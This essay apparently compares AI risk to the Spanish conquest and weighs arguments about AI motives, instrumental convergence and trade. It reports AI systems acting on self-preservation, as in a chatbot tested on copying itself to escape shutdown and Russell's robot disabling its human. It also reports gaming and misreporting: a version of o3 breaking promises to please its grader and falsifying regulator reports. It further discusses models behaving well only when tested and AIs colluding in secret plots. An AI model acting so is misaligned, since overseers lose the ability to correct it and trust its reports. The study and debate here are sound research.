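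Zabel considers understanding the opponent one of the more robust strategies for the weaker side. The Mexica tried to understand the Spaniards. Moctezuma knew where they were and how many had come, but the priests and sages he had search their records for who the newcomers were found almost nothing. In the summer of 1520, while the war was still undecided, the German artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Mexica treasures on display in Brussels, but the Mexica had no way to send anyone to look at Spain.

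Her main conclusion is that the best strategy often remains unclear even in hindsight. This seems right for the Mexica. If Townsend is right that another expedition would have followed, killing Cortés would only have given them more time, and nobody knows what they could have done with it. The conclusion is less convincing for the Tlaxcalans, who tested the newcomers in battle, made themselves indispensable, and obtained better terms than most of their neighbours. But they did so partly by helping to destroy the Mexica, the neighbour with the best chance of resisting.

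## Whether the comparison gives AI human motives

Critics accuse people who use the European-contact analogy of anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human motives or feelings to something without good evidence that it has them. They say these people assume that a superintelligence would want what sixteenth-century adventurers wanted. When Moctezuma offered the Spaniards tribute to turn back, he correctly guessed that they wanted wealth, but nobody can guess with much confidence what a superintelligence would want.

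As an argument, it runs:

1. The conquerors seized other people's countries because they wanted gold, land, status and converts.
2. People have such wants because of human biology and human culture.
3. AI systems have neither.
4. So AI systems do not have those wants.
5. So the conquests are no evidence of what AI systems would do.

The objection applies to the claim about taking, not the one about small forces. Premise 3 is only partly true, because AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing. The last step, from 4 to 5, is weaker, because it holds only if nothing but those human wants could give anyone a reason to seize a country.

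### Intelligence without ambition

In *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the colonial comparison confuses intelligence with motivation. Humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, so people infer that a very intelligent AI would do the same to humanity. Pinker replies that there is no law that intelligent agents "must turn into ruthless conquistadors". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans are intelligent and also want to dominate rivals and amass resources because their brains are products of natural selection, which is competitive. In his view, a system designed by engineers could be just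 as intelligent without having those desires.

Pinker had argued much the same in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think* (2015), writing that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In the later piece he also blames the Great Chain of Being, the old ranking of creatures from lowest to highest, which colonizers applied to peoples to justify their rule.

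Steven Pinker compares the fear of AI to a fear that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. A jet does show that something can have an ability without having desires. But it is a poor model of an AI agent, because people give an agent a goal and leave it to work out the means, which they don't do with a jet.

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue from biology that intelligence doesn't generate a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Animals have a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants. AI systems did not evolve, so they never needed the instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They add that female elephants cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies and that orangutans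 live mostly alone, although males of both species sometimes fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

These animals show that a clever creature may have no interest in ruling others, but a cleverer creature without that interest may still be unsafe to live beside. Oil palm planters have cleared a great deal of the orangutans' forest because they wanted the land, with no ambition to dominate orangutans.

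A more recent form of the objection starts from how people use chatbots. It holds that colonists competed for scarce territory, whereas an AI system has no hunger for resources and produces nothing until prompted, so any goals must belong to the user. This is a fair description of a chatbot waiting for a question. But a prompt can also set a task that takes hundreds of steps, which the user hasn't chosen. Instructions also don't determine what their recipient will do. Cortés exceeded his orders from Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, which were to explore and trade. But he had ambitions of his own, so his case can't show that an AI would go beyond its orders.

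### The coffee robot

Instrumental convergence is the usual reply to all these versions. Step by step, it runs:

1. A system has some goal, and it chooses actions by how much they help to achieve that goal.
2. More resources help with almost any goal, and a shutdown or a change of goal hinders almost any goal.
3. So the system has a reason to gather resources and to prevent people from shutting it down or changing its goal.
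4. People hold most of the resources, and they can shut the system down.
5. So the system has a reason to take resources from people and to stop them from interfering.

None of these steps mentions greed, hatred or pride.

Stuart Russell reduced the argument to a toy example in a public debate with LeCun, Zador and others about the *Scientific American* article. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Russell imagined a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A nearby human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching the coffee always includes pressing the button, although the robot has "no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

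Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, and p is the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. The expected value is 1 − p if the robot leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better for any p above 0, however small.

Zador replied that killing people is risky, because others may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button brings a chance r that somebody stops the robot, pressing is worth 1 − r, and the robot should press only when r is less than p. LeCun replied that any sensible designer would put safeguards into the objective, and compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. If the designer subtracts a penalty c for pressing, the robot should not press when r + c is greater than p. With p at 1 per cent, a penalty worth a fiftieth of a cup of coffee is enough.

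In their article, Zador and LeCun wrote that a machine would not want to take over because it lacked the instinct. LeCun gives a different answer in the debate, and it is a good one. He accepts that a badly designed machine could have a reason to protect itself, but says people would not be stupid enough to build it that way. This answer relies on the competence of engineers and leaves the inference from "no biology" to "no motive" unsupported.

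Engineers can attach a penalty to a button they have thought of, but Russell doubted that they would think of everything. He cited LeCun's own defence of Facebook, which was that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, when problems appeared. Russell took this as proof that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it showed that they can correct one. Both were right about Facebook, but the correction was easy because the platform had no means of resisting it, whereas the coffee robot has a reason to resist.

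LeCun also proposed specialized AI systems that would police the others. Russell called an earlier suggestion of this kind terrifying, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, took him to mean that the policing systems could be misaligned too. The Ming general Wu Sangui took a similar risk in 1644, when he let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him fight rebels. Their dynasty ruled China until 1912.

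Bengio thought the whole dispute was about whether people could handle misaligned values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell would not. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* argues that they should all have estimated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that training produces such behaviour, given the goals AI systems are likely to have. Russell's example has a single goal and a button with no penalty for pressing it. It proves that a system without human feelings can have a reason to harm people, but it doesn't show how often such cases would occur.

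### How far a goal has to reach

Instrumental convergence shows that a system with a goal has a reason to take resources. It assumes that the goal is lasting and ambitious enough to make taking them worthwhile, and that the system pursues it consistently. LeCun made part of this point when he said that once the coffee has arrived, the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself and you can turn it off. A goal as limited as getting one cup of coffee also gives the robot no reason to conquer territory.

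*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens human survival, challenges both assumptions. On the length of goals, Grace notes that a person who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little economic reason to train AI systems with very long-term goals. She allows that such goals could also arise without anyone intending them.

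Whether a system would do better by trying to seize control can depend heavily on how much it discounts future output. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system produces one unit a year of whatever it values. It could instead spend ten years producing nothing while it tries to seize control, with a 20 per cent chance of producing ten units a year from then on and an 80 per cent chance of never producing anything again. If it values each year's output at γ times the previous year's, carrying on is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the attempt is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). The attempt is better only if γ is above about 0.93. At 0.95 it is worth 1.2 times as much as carrying on, and at 0.90 only 0.7 times as much.

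A modest preference for the near future is therefore enough to keep this system peaceful. But if seizing control took one year instead of ten, the threshold would fall from 0.93 to 0.5. The protection Grace describes weakens as AI systems get better at taking over, so their motives can't be assessed entirely apart from their power.

Her other objection is that "goal-directed" covers too many kinds of system. She describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Only systems towards the far end look for every opportunity to advance their goal, and she calls the rest pseudo-agents. One could be a machine made of an enormous number of if-then rules that reliably tidies your house but never searches for new and strange ways to tidy it. Another might plan strategy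 and forecast the market to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains. Customers may prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

This is a strong objection to the idea that any goal leads to takeover. It leaves open how much consistency a dangerous system would need, which Grace says is an empirical matter. She counts humans as pseudo-agents too, though ones close enough to the far end "to be alarming". The conquistadors, who fought a civil war among themselves in Peru, were not very consistent, so conquest doesn't require a perfect maximizer. But they did have long-term goals, such as acquiring estates to leave to their children, so their success is no evidence that a system with short-term goals would try anything similar.

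### Aims that come from training

In 2018, Pinker wrote that no AI program had moved towards taking over the lab. Researchers now have experiments on what AI systems aim at, although some of the best-known stories support weaker conclusions than people draw from them.

Geoffrey Hinton has told a story about a chatbot facing shutdown, concluding, "They want to survive like we do." According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the researchers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email explaining that its owners were shutting it down because they no longer wanted this, and told it how it might copy itself to another server. When the magazine asked Hinton whether Claude, Anthropic's model, has a survival instinct, he said instead that any sufficiently intelligent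 agent that can create subgoals will work out that it needs to survive. This is the coffee argument, which doesn't require AI to want survival the way humans do. The test also gave the chatbot a single overriding goal, which Grace doubts AI systems will have.

A better experiment compares what a model does under different beliefs. Much of current models' training is reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, both lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which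 the grader preferred one thing and some other party preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They call the original model a reward-seeker to the extent that the copies' behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and must then choose between keeping its word and completing a coding task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

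| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Believed the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the more striking result is the large drop in that rate once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, and in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law as training went on. Its choices changed much less when the documents set those other parties against each other.

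Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it usually identified the right one. The method did worst with a model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. In two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one point of style was larger than in the original models, at 86 points compared with 33 in one and 15 compared with 2 in the other. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

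A model with no evolutionary past acquired a tendency that its developers had not intended, which weakens the argument from biology. This happened because training, like evolution, is a form of selection and strengthens whatever scores well, regardless of the reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

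The results also count against another of Pinker's arguments. He thought it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet cause havoc by misunderstanding its instructions, since grasping what a speaker means is part of intelligence. In one transcript, the late version of o3 recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, then made the promise and broke it. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation explains how the model could understand what people wanted and still not be motivated to do it.

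Still, a model that tries to please its grader has very different motives from Cortés. If its aim is a high score on the present task, that aim is short-lived. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case a reward-seeking model might try to seize the process that hands out rewards, but their experiments did not look for this.

A second finding bears on how long an AI system's aims might last. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes reasoning found in a Chinese language model's transcripts, which the researchers read after routine evaluations. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its present outputs and that its actions could therefore shape later models. When deciding what to do, it sometimes considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. The researchers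 had not tried to provoke this reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training.

In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. But a model could use the same reasoning to protect goals its developers would reject, by behaving well until training ended. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking. If so, a short-lived aim led to concern for what happens after the task, which would answer part of Grace's objection. But examples from transcripts show only that the reasoning occurs, and nobody knows whether it would make a more capable model's goals last.

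The two findings weaken the claim that AI systems cannot have aims of their own. But no model in these studies sought territory, subjects or control over the future, so the far-reaching goal that a takeover requires remains an assumption.

### Cortés without his human motives

Listing Cortés's motives and removing any that require a human body or society can show how much of the analogy still holds despite the objection that it gives AI human motives.

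| What moved Cortés | What it depended on | What remains for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | A society that prized it | A use for resources of some kind |
| Land and labour | Income, heirs and a place among landowners | A use for space, energy and computers, and for workers until machines replace them |
| Titles and honour | Other people's esteem | Nothing |
| Converts | A religion | Nothing |
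| Escaping arrest | A body that the governor could imprison or hang | A reason to avoid a shutdown before it finishes |
| Beating other Spaniards to the prize | Competition for something only one could have | A reason to act before a rival system does |

The entries that survive the test are all means to other ends. Cortés needed resources, freedom from arrest and a lead over his rivals in order to become rich and honoured, but wealth and honour fail the test. An AI system would need some other end, one large enough to justify the effort. That end would have to come from training or an instruction, so the evidence for it has to come from studying AI systems rather than history.

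The Portuguese wanted trade, the friars wanted converts and the East India Company wanted revenue, but all of them ended up seeking control over other people's territory. This may support instrumental convergence, since control is useful for almost any purpose. But they were all human, and they may instead have converged because people who reach positions of command tend to enjoy it. A tumour draws a blood supply to itself and evades the immune system without wanting anything, so it is an example that doesn't depend on human motives. However, a tumour contains the cells that grew and survived best, and it is not clear that AI training favours anything comparable.

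The objection that the comparison gives AI human motives is sound against anyone who expects AI systems to be greedy or cruel because the conquistadors were, but it offers little reassurance, because some of the motives it rules out kept people alive. Spanish colonists needed living people to provide tribute and labour, and missionaries needed them as converts. Some Spaniards also felt pity. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas spent decades protesting against the treatment of Indigenous people, and his campaign helped to bring about the New Laws of 1542, which restricted forced labour, though the Crown gave way on much of this after colonists resisted. A machine without human motives would have no wish to torment anyone, but it would also feel no pity, and it would not need human subjects once other machines could do the work.

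## Whether AI resembles a foreign arrival

When Cortés met Moctezuma, their societies had developed apart for more than ten thousand years, and neither had taught or influenced the other. Comparing AI to the conquistadors implies that AI and humans are similarly separate, and that AI has motives like the conquerors', though people who make the comparison usually don't mention the separation.

Much of what happened in Mexico followed from that separation, which left the Mexica with no immunity to smallpox, no experience of cavalry and almost no records they could use to identify the newcomers. The Indian Ocean is a weaker example of such separation, because Europeans had bought Asian spices through middlemen since Roman times. Albuquerque was a new kind of visitor there, but he came from a known part of the world.

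People build AI systems, train them on large amounts of human writing, test them and put them to work. The comparison with Cortés would be closer if the Mexica had raised him from infancy, taught him Nahuatl, examined him regularly and given him a job in the palace. It is less clear that this difference makes AI less dangerous, since systems trained and employed by people may also learn how those people defend themselves.

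### The second-species argument

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote the 2021 report on power-seeking AI, gives what he considers the most succinct argument for AI risk. Its one premise is that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with the full range of human cognitive abilities, "would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans". Its conclusion is "That's scary." He says this is "very far from airtight logic", but he likes it as a prompt to intuition when he has only two sentences. His even shorter version is that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. When he has more time, he adds that people would be unable to stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflicted with theirs.

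That addition matters because a more powerful species is a danger only if its goals conflict with human ones and people can't stop it, and the short version gives no reason to expect the conflict. But the second-species argument doesn't require a foreign arrival either. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor and a planet, and chimpanzees are at our mercy because we are more powerful. Pointing out that people make AI therefore doesn't answer the argument, since in Carlsmith's shorter version the chimpanzees invent the humans.

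Comparing AI to aliens adds the idea that it arrives from elsewhere. Carlsmith repeats the usual question, what if you learned that aliens were on their way to Earth, and then gives the obvious objection that "we get to build the aliens in question". Humans could not influence the character of aliens who were already on their way. The comparison to conquest adds a historical record of what one group did to another, but those groups were equally intelligent. These additions make the danger easier to picture, but each could turn out to be false of AI.

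Carlsmith also regrets that a story about conflict leaves so little room for wonder at a new kind of mind. But he warns against naive wonder, using the example of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska until one killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. A man who helped clear up the site said that Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects that, by contrast, "the AIs will be wearing human costumes". Developers train AIs to seem human, and the AIs may have incentives to seem more human than they are. That could make it harder for people to recognize an AI as foreign than it was for the Mexica to recognize Cortés as a stranger.

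Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses first contact more hopefully in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay begins with a scene from the film *Contact* in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilization. She would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Here the aliens are older survivors whose advice humanity could use, and AI is part of humanity's own adolescence.

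### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, who had argued in 2020 that disease explains the fall of the American empires, later turned against most AI analogies. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), he complained that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments and that speakers often intend them that way. He argued that listeners then feel they have a specific, credible model of how AI will behave, even if no such model exists. His ten examples include Stuart Russell's comparison of AI to a superior alien species invited to be our slaves, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's use of the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, and Carlsmith's suggestion of an engineered virus. None of the ten mentions conquest, though Russell's aliens come closest.

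Barnett's main charge is that people choose analogies for the feeling they evoke. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, had relayed a comparison to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could "tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. He thought the chimpanzee worked well to show that AI could turn on its makers, but that showing this was plausible required a reason to prefer the chimpanzee to the dog, and he could see none.

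Barnett made the same complaint about writers who compare AI training to human evolution, when they could have compared it to what a person learns in a lifetime. He also suspected a double standard. Cotra rejected the comparison of AI with Google Maps because people decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, whereas nobody designs modern AI systems that way. Barnett agreed with her, but asked for the same rigour in comparisons with chimpanzees.

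He did not want to ban analogies. In a footnote he distinguishes using one to explain a concept, to evoke a picture, or as a case in a reference class, from which to estimate how often something happens. He considers the first two generally bad as arguments. He thinks cases from a reference class are also weak evidence until someone has deliberately searched for all the relevant ones. The line in *Genesis* about conquistadors only evokes a picture, while Kokotajlo offered his three conquerors as cases from a reference class and made some effort to look for failures.

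Barnett then described his own picture of the future, which he called deliberately evocative and not an argument. He expects AIs to be "born directly into our society", where people will shape them to fill "largely human-shaped holes in our world". He expects them to speak human languages, share many human concepts, work alongside people everywhere and befriend hundreds of millions of people. In his picture, people will inspect AIs and select among them, progress will probably be incremental, and oversight will increase as AI's effects grow. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of 2024 trends, and said that plenty could still go wrong.

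David Manheim, a commenter, replied that this was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". He argued that nobody had a working theory of how these systems think, so Barnett's forecast also rested on informal judgement. Even the word "straightforward" relies on the metaphor of an unbending line, and Manheim saw no obvious reason to trust that metaphor more than a comparison with other minds. He said readers can at least see what the argument is when it uses an analogy, but accepted that analogies would be better if people tied them to concrete predictions.

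Manheim is right that extrapolating a trend means comparing AI now with AI later. But that comparison is closer than one with chimpanzees, because similar companies will probably build the later systems using related methods. Extrapolation fails when whatever sustained the trend changes. Barnett's picture depends on people being able to evaluate and correct AIs, and he applied it to the period when AIs match human intelligence and begin to exceed it slightly. His picture offers little guidance about a superintelligence, which is what most people who compare AI to aliens have in mind.

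Another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested that writers should pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain where AI lies between them. This works well for Barnett's dog and chimpanzee. People have bred dogs over thousands of years to live with humans, while a chimpanzee raised in a house is still a wild animal. The contrast gives a reason to ask whether training changes an AI system as deeply as breeding changed wolves, or only as much as a kind upbringing changes a chimpanzee, though only studying AI systems can answer that.

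### Strangers or descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, rejects the idea of a foreign arrival. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, which means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. He thinks part of the fear is prejudice against metal minds and part is fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

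A few months later, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he wrote that AIs are not "co-existing competing aliens" but "literally our descendants". He argued that:

1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than in DNA.
3. People are giving AIs human tendencies, such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help to build.
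4. AIs are therefore human descendants, and natural selection generally favours instincts to favour your descendants, however strange they are.

He compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth because people living in space might one day outnumber and kill those on Earth. He says that before anyone lives in space, there is no rival group to oppose, only different kinds of descendants.

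The conclusion depends heavily on the broad definition of genes. Under that definition, the Nahua assistants who worked on the Florentine Codex would count as descendants of Spain, because friars had taught them Latin and Christianity. Natural selection is also a poor guide to what people should want, and people who use contraception already reject it as one.

Descent doesn't guarantee good treatment either. In 1658 the Mughal prince Aurangzeb confined his father, the emperor Shah Jahan, in the fort at Agra, where Shah Jahan remained until he died in 1666. Descendants can also be as hard to predict as strangers. In the dialogue about the strange ship, the people of 1825 couldn't guess what weapons the visitors coming through the portal would have, even if the visitors were their own descendants.

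Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, makes another argument that doesn't depend on his definition. He assumes that human cultures are very changeable, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People's biological descendants would then soon have very different values, possibly while people alive today are still alive to come into conflict with them. He concludes that the future's inhabitants were never going to share our values by default, with or without AI. Most of his readers replied that even greatly changed humans would share far more of the readers' values than AIs would, but he complained that they couldn't say much about why.

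As Carlsmith restates the charge in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to want a worthless future. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, which would make the extra fear an arbitrary preference for one's own group. He expects AIs to behave because people will design them to "think and act roughly like humans" so that they fit into human social roles, and because law and social disapproval will restrain them as they restrain everyone else.

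Carlsmith replies that Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that people will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have values like ours. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws protecting humans will keep working once AIs hold most of the hard power. Both points seem right. An employer can see how well someone works but has to guess at the motive. Adapting to a role in training does not show that an AI has values like ours either, since the version of OpenAI's o3 that learned to side with its grader had also adapted to the role its training gave it. The point about law is stronger, because the Crown's promises to Māori chiefs at Waitangi did not prevent the later confiscations.

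Carlsmith also thinks that some differences are worth fearing. If Bob differs from you in liking to murder people, you have good reason to keep him away from power. And if Hanson is right that future humans' values would horrify us even after we had thought them through, Carlsmith says this would be a reason to exert more control over the future, not less. But he finds such control uncomfortable, and he credits Hanson with noticing something that writers on AI risk should take seriously.

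A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised another part of Hanson's case, that AIs may not all be on the same side. Clever people could join forces against everybody else, but they don't, because being clever gives them no common cause. Conspirators also have to share their plans, and each person they tell may expose them. If each of 100 AIs has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting a plot, the plot has only about a 13 per cent chance of staying secret. But 100 copies of one model are not independent, and if they would all make the same choice, that chance rises to 98 per cent.

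### What makers can see and change

Moctezuma could have the Spaniards watched, but he couldn't change what Cortés wanted or read his thoughts. AI developers can do something like both, because they choose what a model learns from and which behaviour to reward, and they can study its internal workings, a practice researchers call interpretability.

In late 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith gave several reasons in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* to doubt that current models are like aliens. They learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text, so later training can use them. Natural selection, by contrast, could not aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had that concept. Interpretability researchers often find representations inside models that people can recognize, although he warned of "serious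 selection effects" in this evidence. Fairly basic training on human feedback has also produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations.

He still finds it plausible that the models' motives would look very strange if people really understood them. He got that impression from model reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in a study of scheming. In one transcript, the model keeps repeating the phrase "they parted illusions" while considering whether to cheat.

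Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. In an invented example, a reader first thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and expects a new model to do something alarming with probability 0.6 if it is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. An alarming incident should raise the reader's probability that alignment is hard from 0.5 to 0.75, and the absence of one should lower it to 0.33. But if a badly aligned model can tell when people are testing it, it may produce no more incidents than a well-aligned one. Both probabilities of an incident would then be 0.2, and good behaviour in tests should leave the reader's estimate at 0.5.

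Yudkowsky and Soares think training an AI on human writing helps only a little in getting it to care about the right things. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on their book's website, they compare this to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare. The monkeys' chances improve astronomically, but they will still fail. They argue that an AI can learn facts about the word "kindness" without pursuing kindness as people mean it, and that "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target".

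The monkeys fail because their chances are so tiny, and nobody has shown that developers' chances are nearly as small. Carlsmith gives a better reply, about how precisely an AI's values need to be right. He accepts that an AI trusted to run the world unsupervised would need almost perfect values. But he thinks an AI that follows instructions and refuses chances to seize power could have quite strange motives and still be safe. Similarly, an image classifier can misread a doctored picture that would fool no human and still be reliable enough for ordinary use. Even so, he says that relying on strange systems smarter than people to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous".

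### A newcomer who knows the language

When Cortés reached Tenochtitlan, he needed two interpreters to speak to Moctezuma. He spoke Spanish to Gerónimo de Aguilar, a castaway who had learned Maya. Aguilar then spoke Maya to Malintzin, who had been a slave, and she translated it into Nahuatl. Cortés also learned from local people which towns resented the Mexica. An AI system, by contrast, needs no interpreter, and its training data already includes histories, laws, technical manuals and many complaints about employers and governments. Its customers may also give it their files, email and passwords.

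Hanson dislikes the comparison with aliens, but he still sees a danger here. The worst failures he expects in an economy with many competing AIs resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners. He also writes in Quillette that AIs would probably collect what economists call agency rents, the benefits managers can take for themselves when distant owners can't see what is going on. Some people fear that these rents would grow with the gap in intelligence between AIs and humans. Hanson says that economic research so far doesn't support this. That research, however, concerns human managers, who are not much more intelligent than the owners.

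Dishonest managers and plotting officers already have a position, a good reputation and legitimate access, so they are better comparisons than Cortés for an AI that works inside a bank or a ministry. Some rulers have lost power to servants they raised themselves. In the 1240s the Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought Turkic boys from the steppe, brought them up as Muslims and trained them as cavalry. These slave soldiers, called mamluks, served him well, but their upbringing had made them loyal to him, and that loyalty did not carry over to his successor. In 1250, within months of his death, they killed his son and heir, who had begun to promote his own men over them. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

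Leong's advice to look for a rival case is useful here too. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers called janissaries. The janissaries overthrew several sultans, but each time another member of the same dynasty took the throne, and in 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps.

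## Trade, land and life after conquest

The mamluks who took power in Egypt in 1250 lived on taxes from the land, so they had a good reason to keep its farmers alive. AI systems that took over might have no such reason. They might trade with people, rule them, push them off their land or leave them alone.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky used colonial America to argue against relying on trade for safety from AI. Some people who expect AI to be safe appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replied that this principle never guaranteed that Europeans in the Americas would profit more from peaceful trade than from seizing territory, because the land could be worth more to them than its inhabitants' work.

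### What comparative advantage promises

Yudkowsky explains the principle with two invented countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so both gain by trading at two buns per hot dog, even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

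The theorem compares trading with not trading, and leaves out what Freedonia could gain by invading Sylvania and using its fields. A reader of the LessWrong post *Comparative advantage and AI* observed that the theorem assumes both sides have the option of being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, makes a similar point about his other example, the horses that went to glue factories once people had cars. Horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out, so the theorem never applied to them.

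An invented example shows what the theorem leaves out. A people offers settlers 20 units of wealth a year in trade. If the settlers took the land, they would draw 500 a year from it, and conquest would cost them the equivalent of 150 a year. Trade is 20 better than no contact, but seizing the land leaves the settlers with 350. Trade wins only if it is worth more than the yield of the land minus the cost of conquest. Changing one number at a time, that happens if

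- conquest costs more than 480 a year,
- the land yields less than 170,
- or trade brings in more than 350.

The weaker side can try to make conquest harder or trade more valuable. Māori did both better than Aboriginal Australians could, and they kept somewhat more of what they had. But the weaker side has little control over how much a newcomer can get out of the land.

*Comparative advantage and AI* says that colonists did not trade much with Native Americans and often imposed the deals they did make. A commenter called this "wildly mistaken", citing the fur and deerskin trades, the large tracts that colonists bought, and the use of wampum, Native American shell beads, as legal currency in Massachusetts. The post's author replied that the trade was still minor compared with the theft. Both can be right, because Native Americans could be valuable partners to fur merchants, who needed hunters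 who knew the country, and an obstacle to the farmers who came later and wanted the hunting grounds.

Even where trade continues, it may not pay enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine can do a day's human work for ten cents, including the earnings it gives up by not doing other work, nobody has a reason to pay a person more than that. A person who also has to bid against machines for farmland and electricity could starve even if everyone honors their contracts.

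### Whether a bargain is cheaper than war

Matthew Barnett has argued that AI systems would probably compromise with people rather than fight them. He was discussing a paper in which Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett said that when both sides are rational, well informed and able to negotiate, they usually lose more by going to war than by striking a bargain. He thought this held however much their values or power differed. In standard economic models, strangers, firms and countries care nothing for one another, yet war is rarely the normal outcome.

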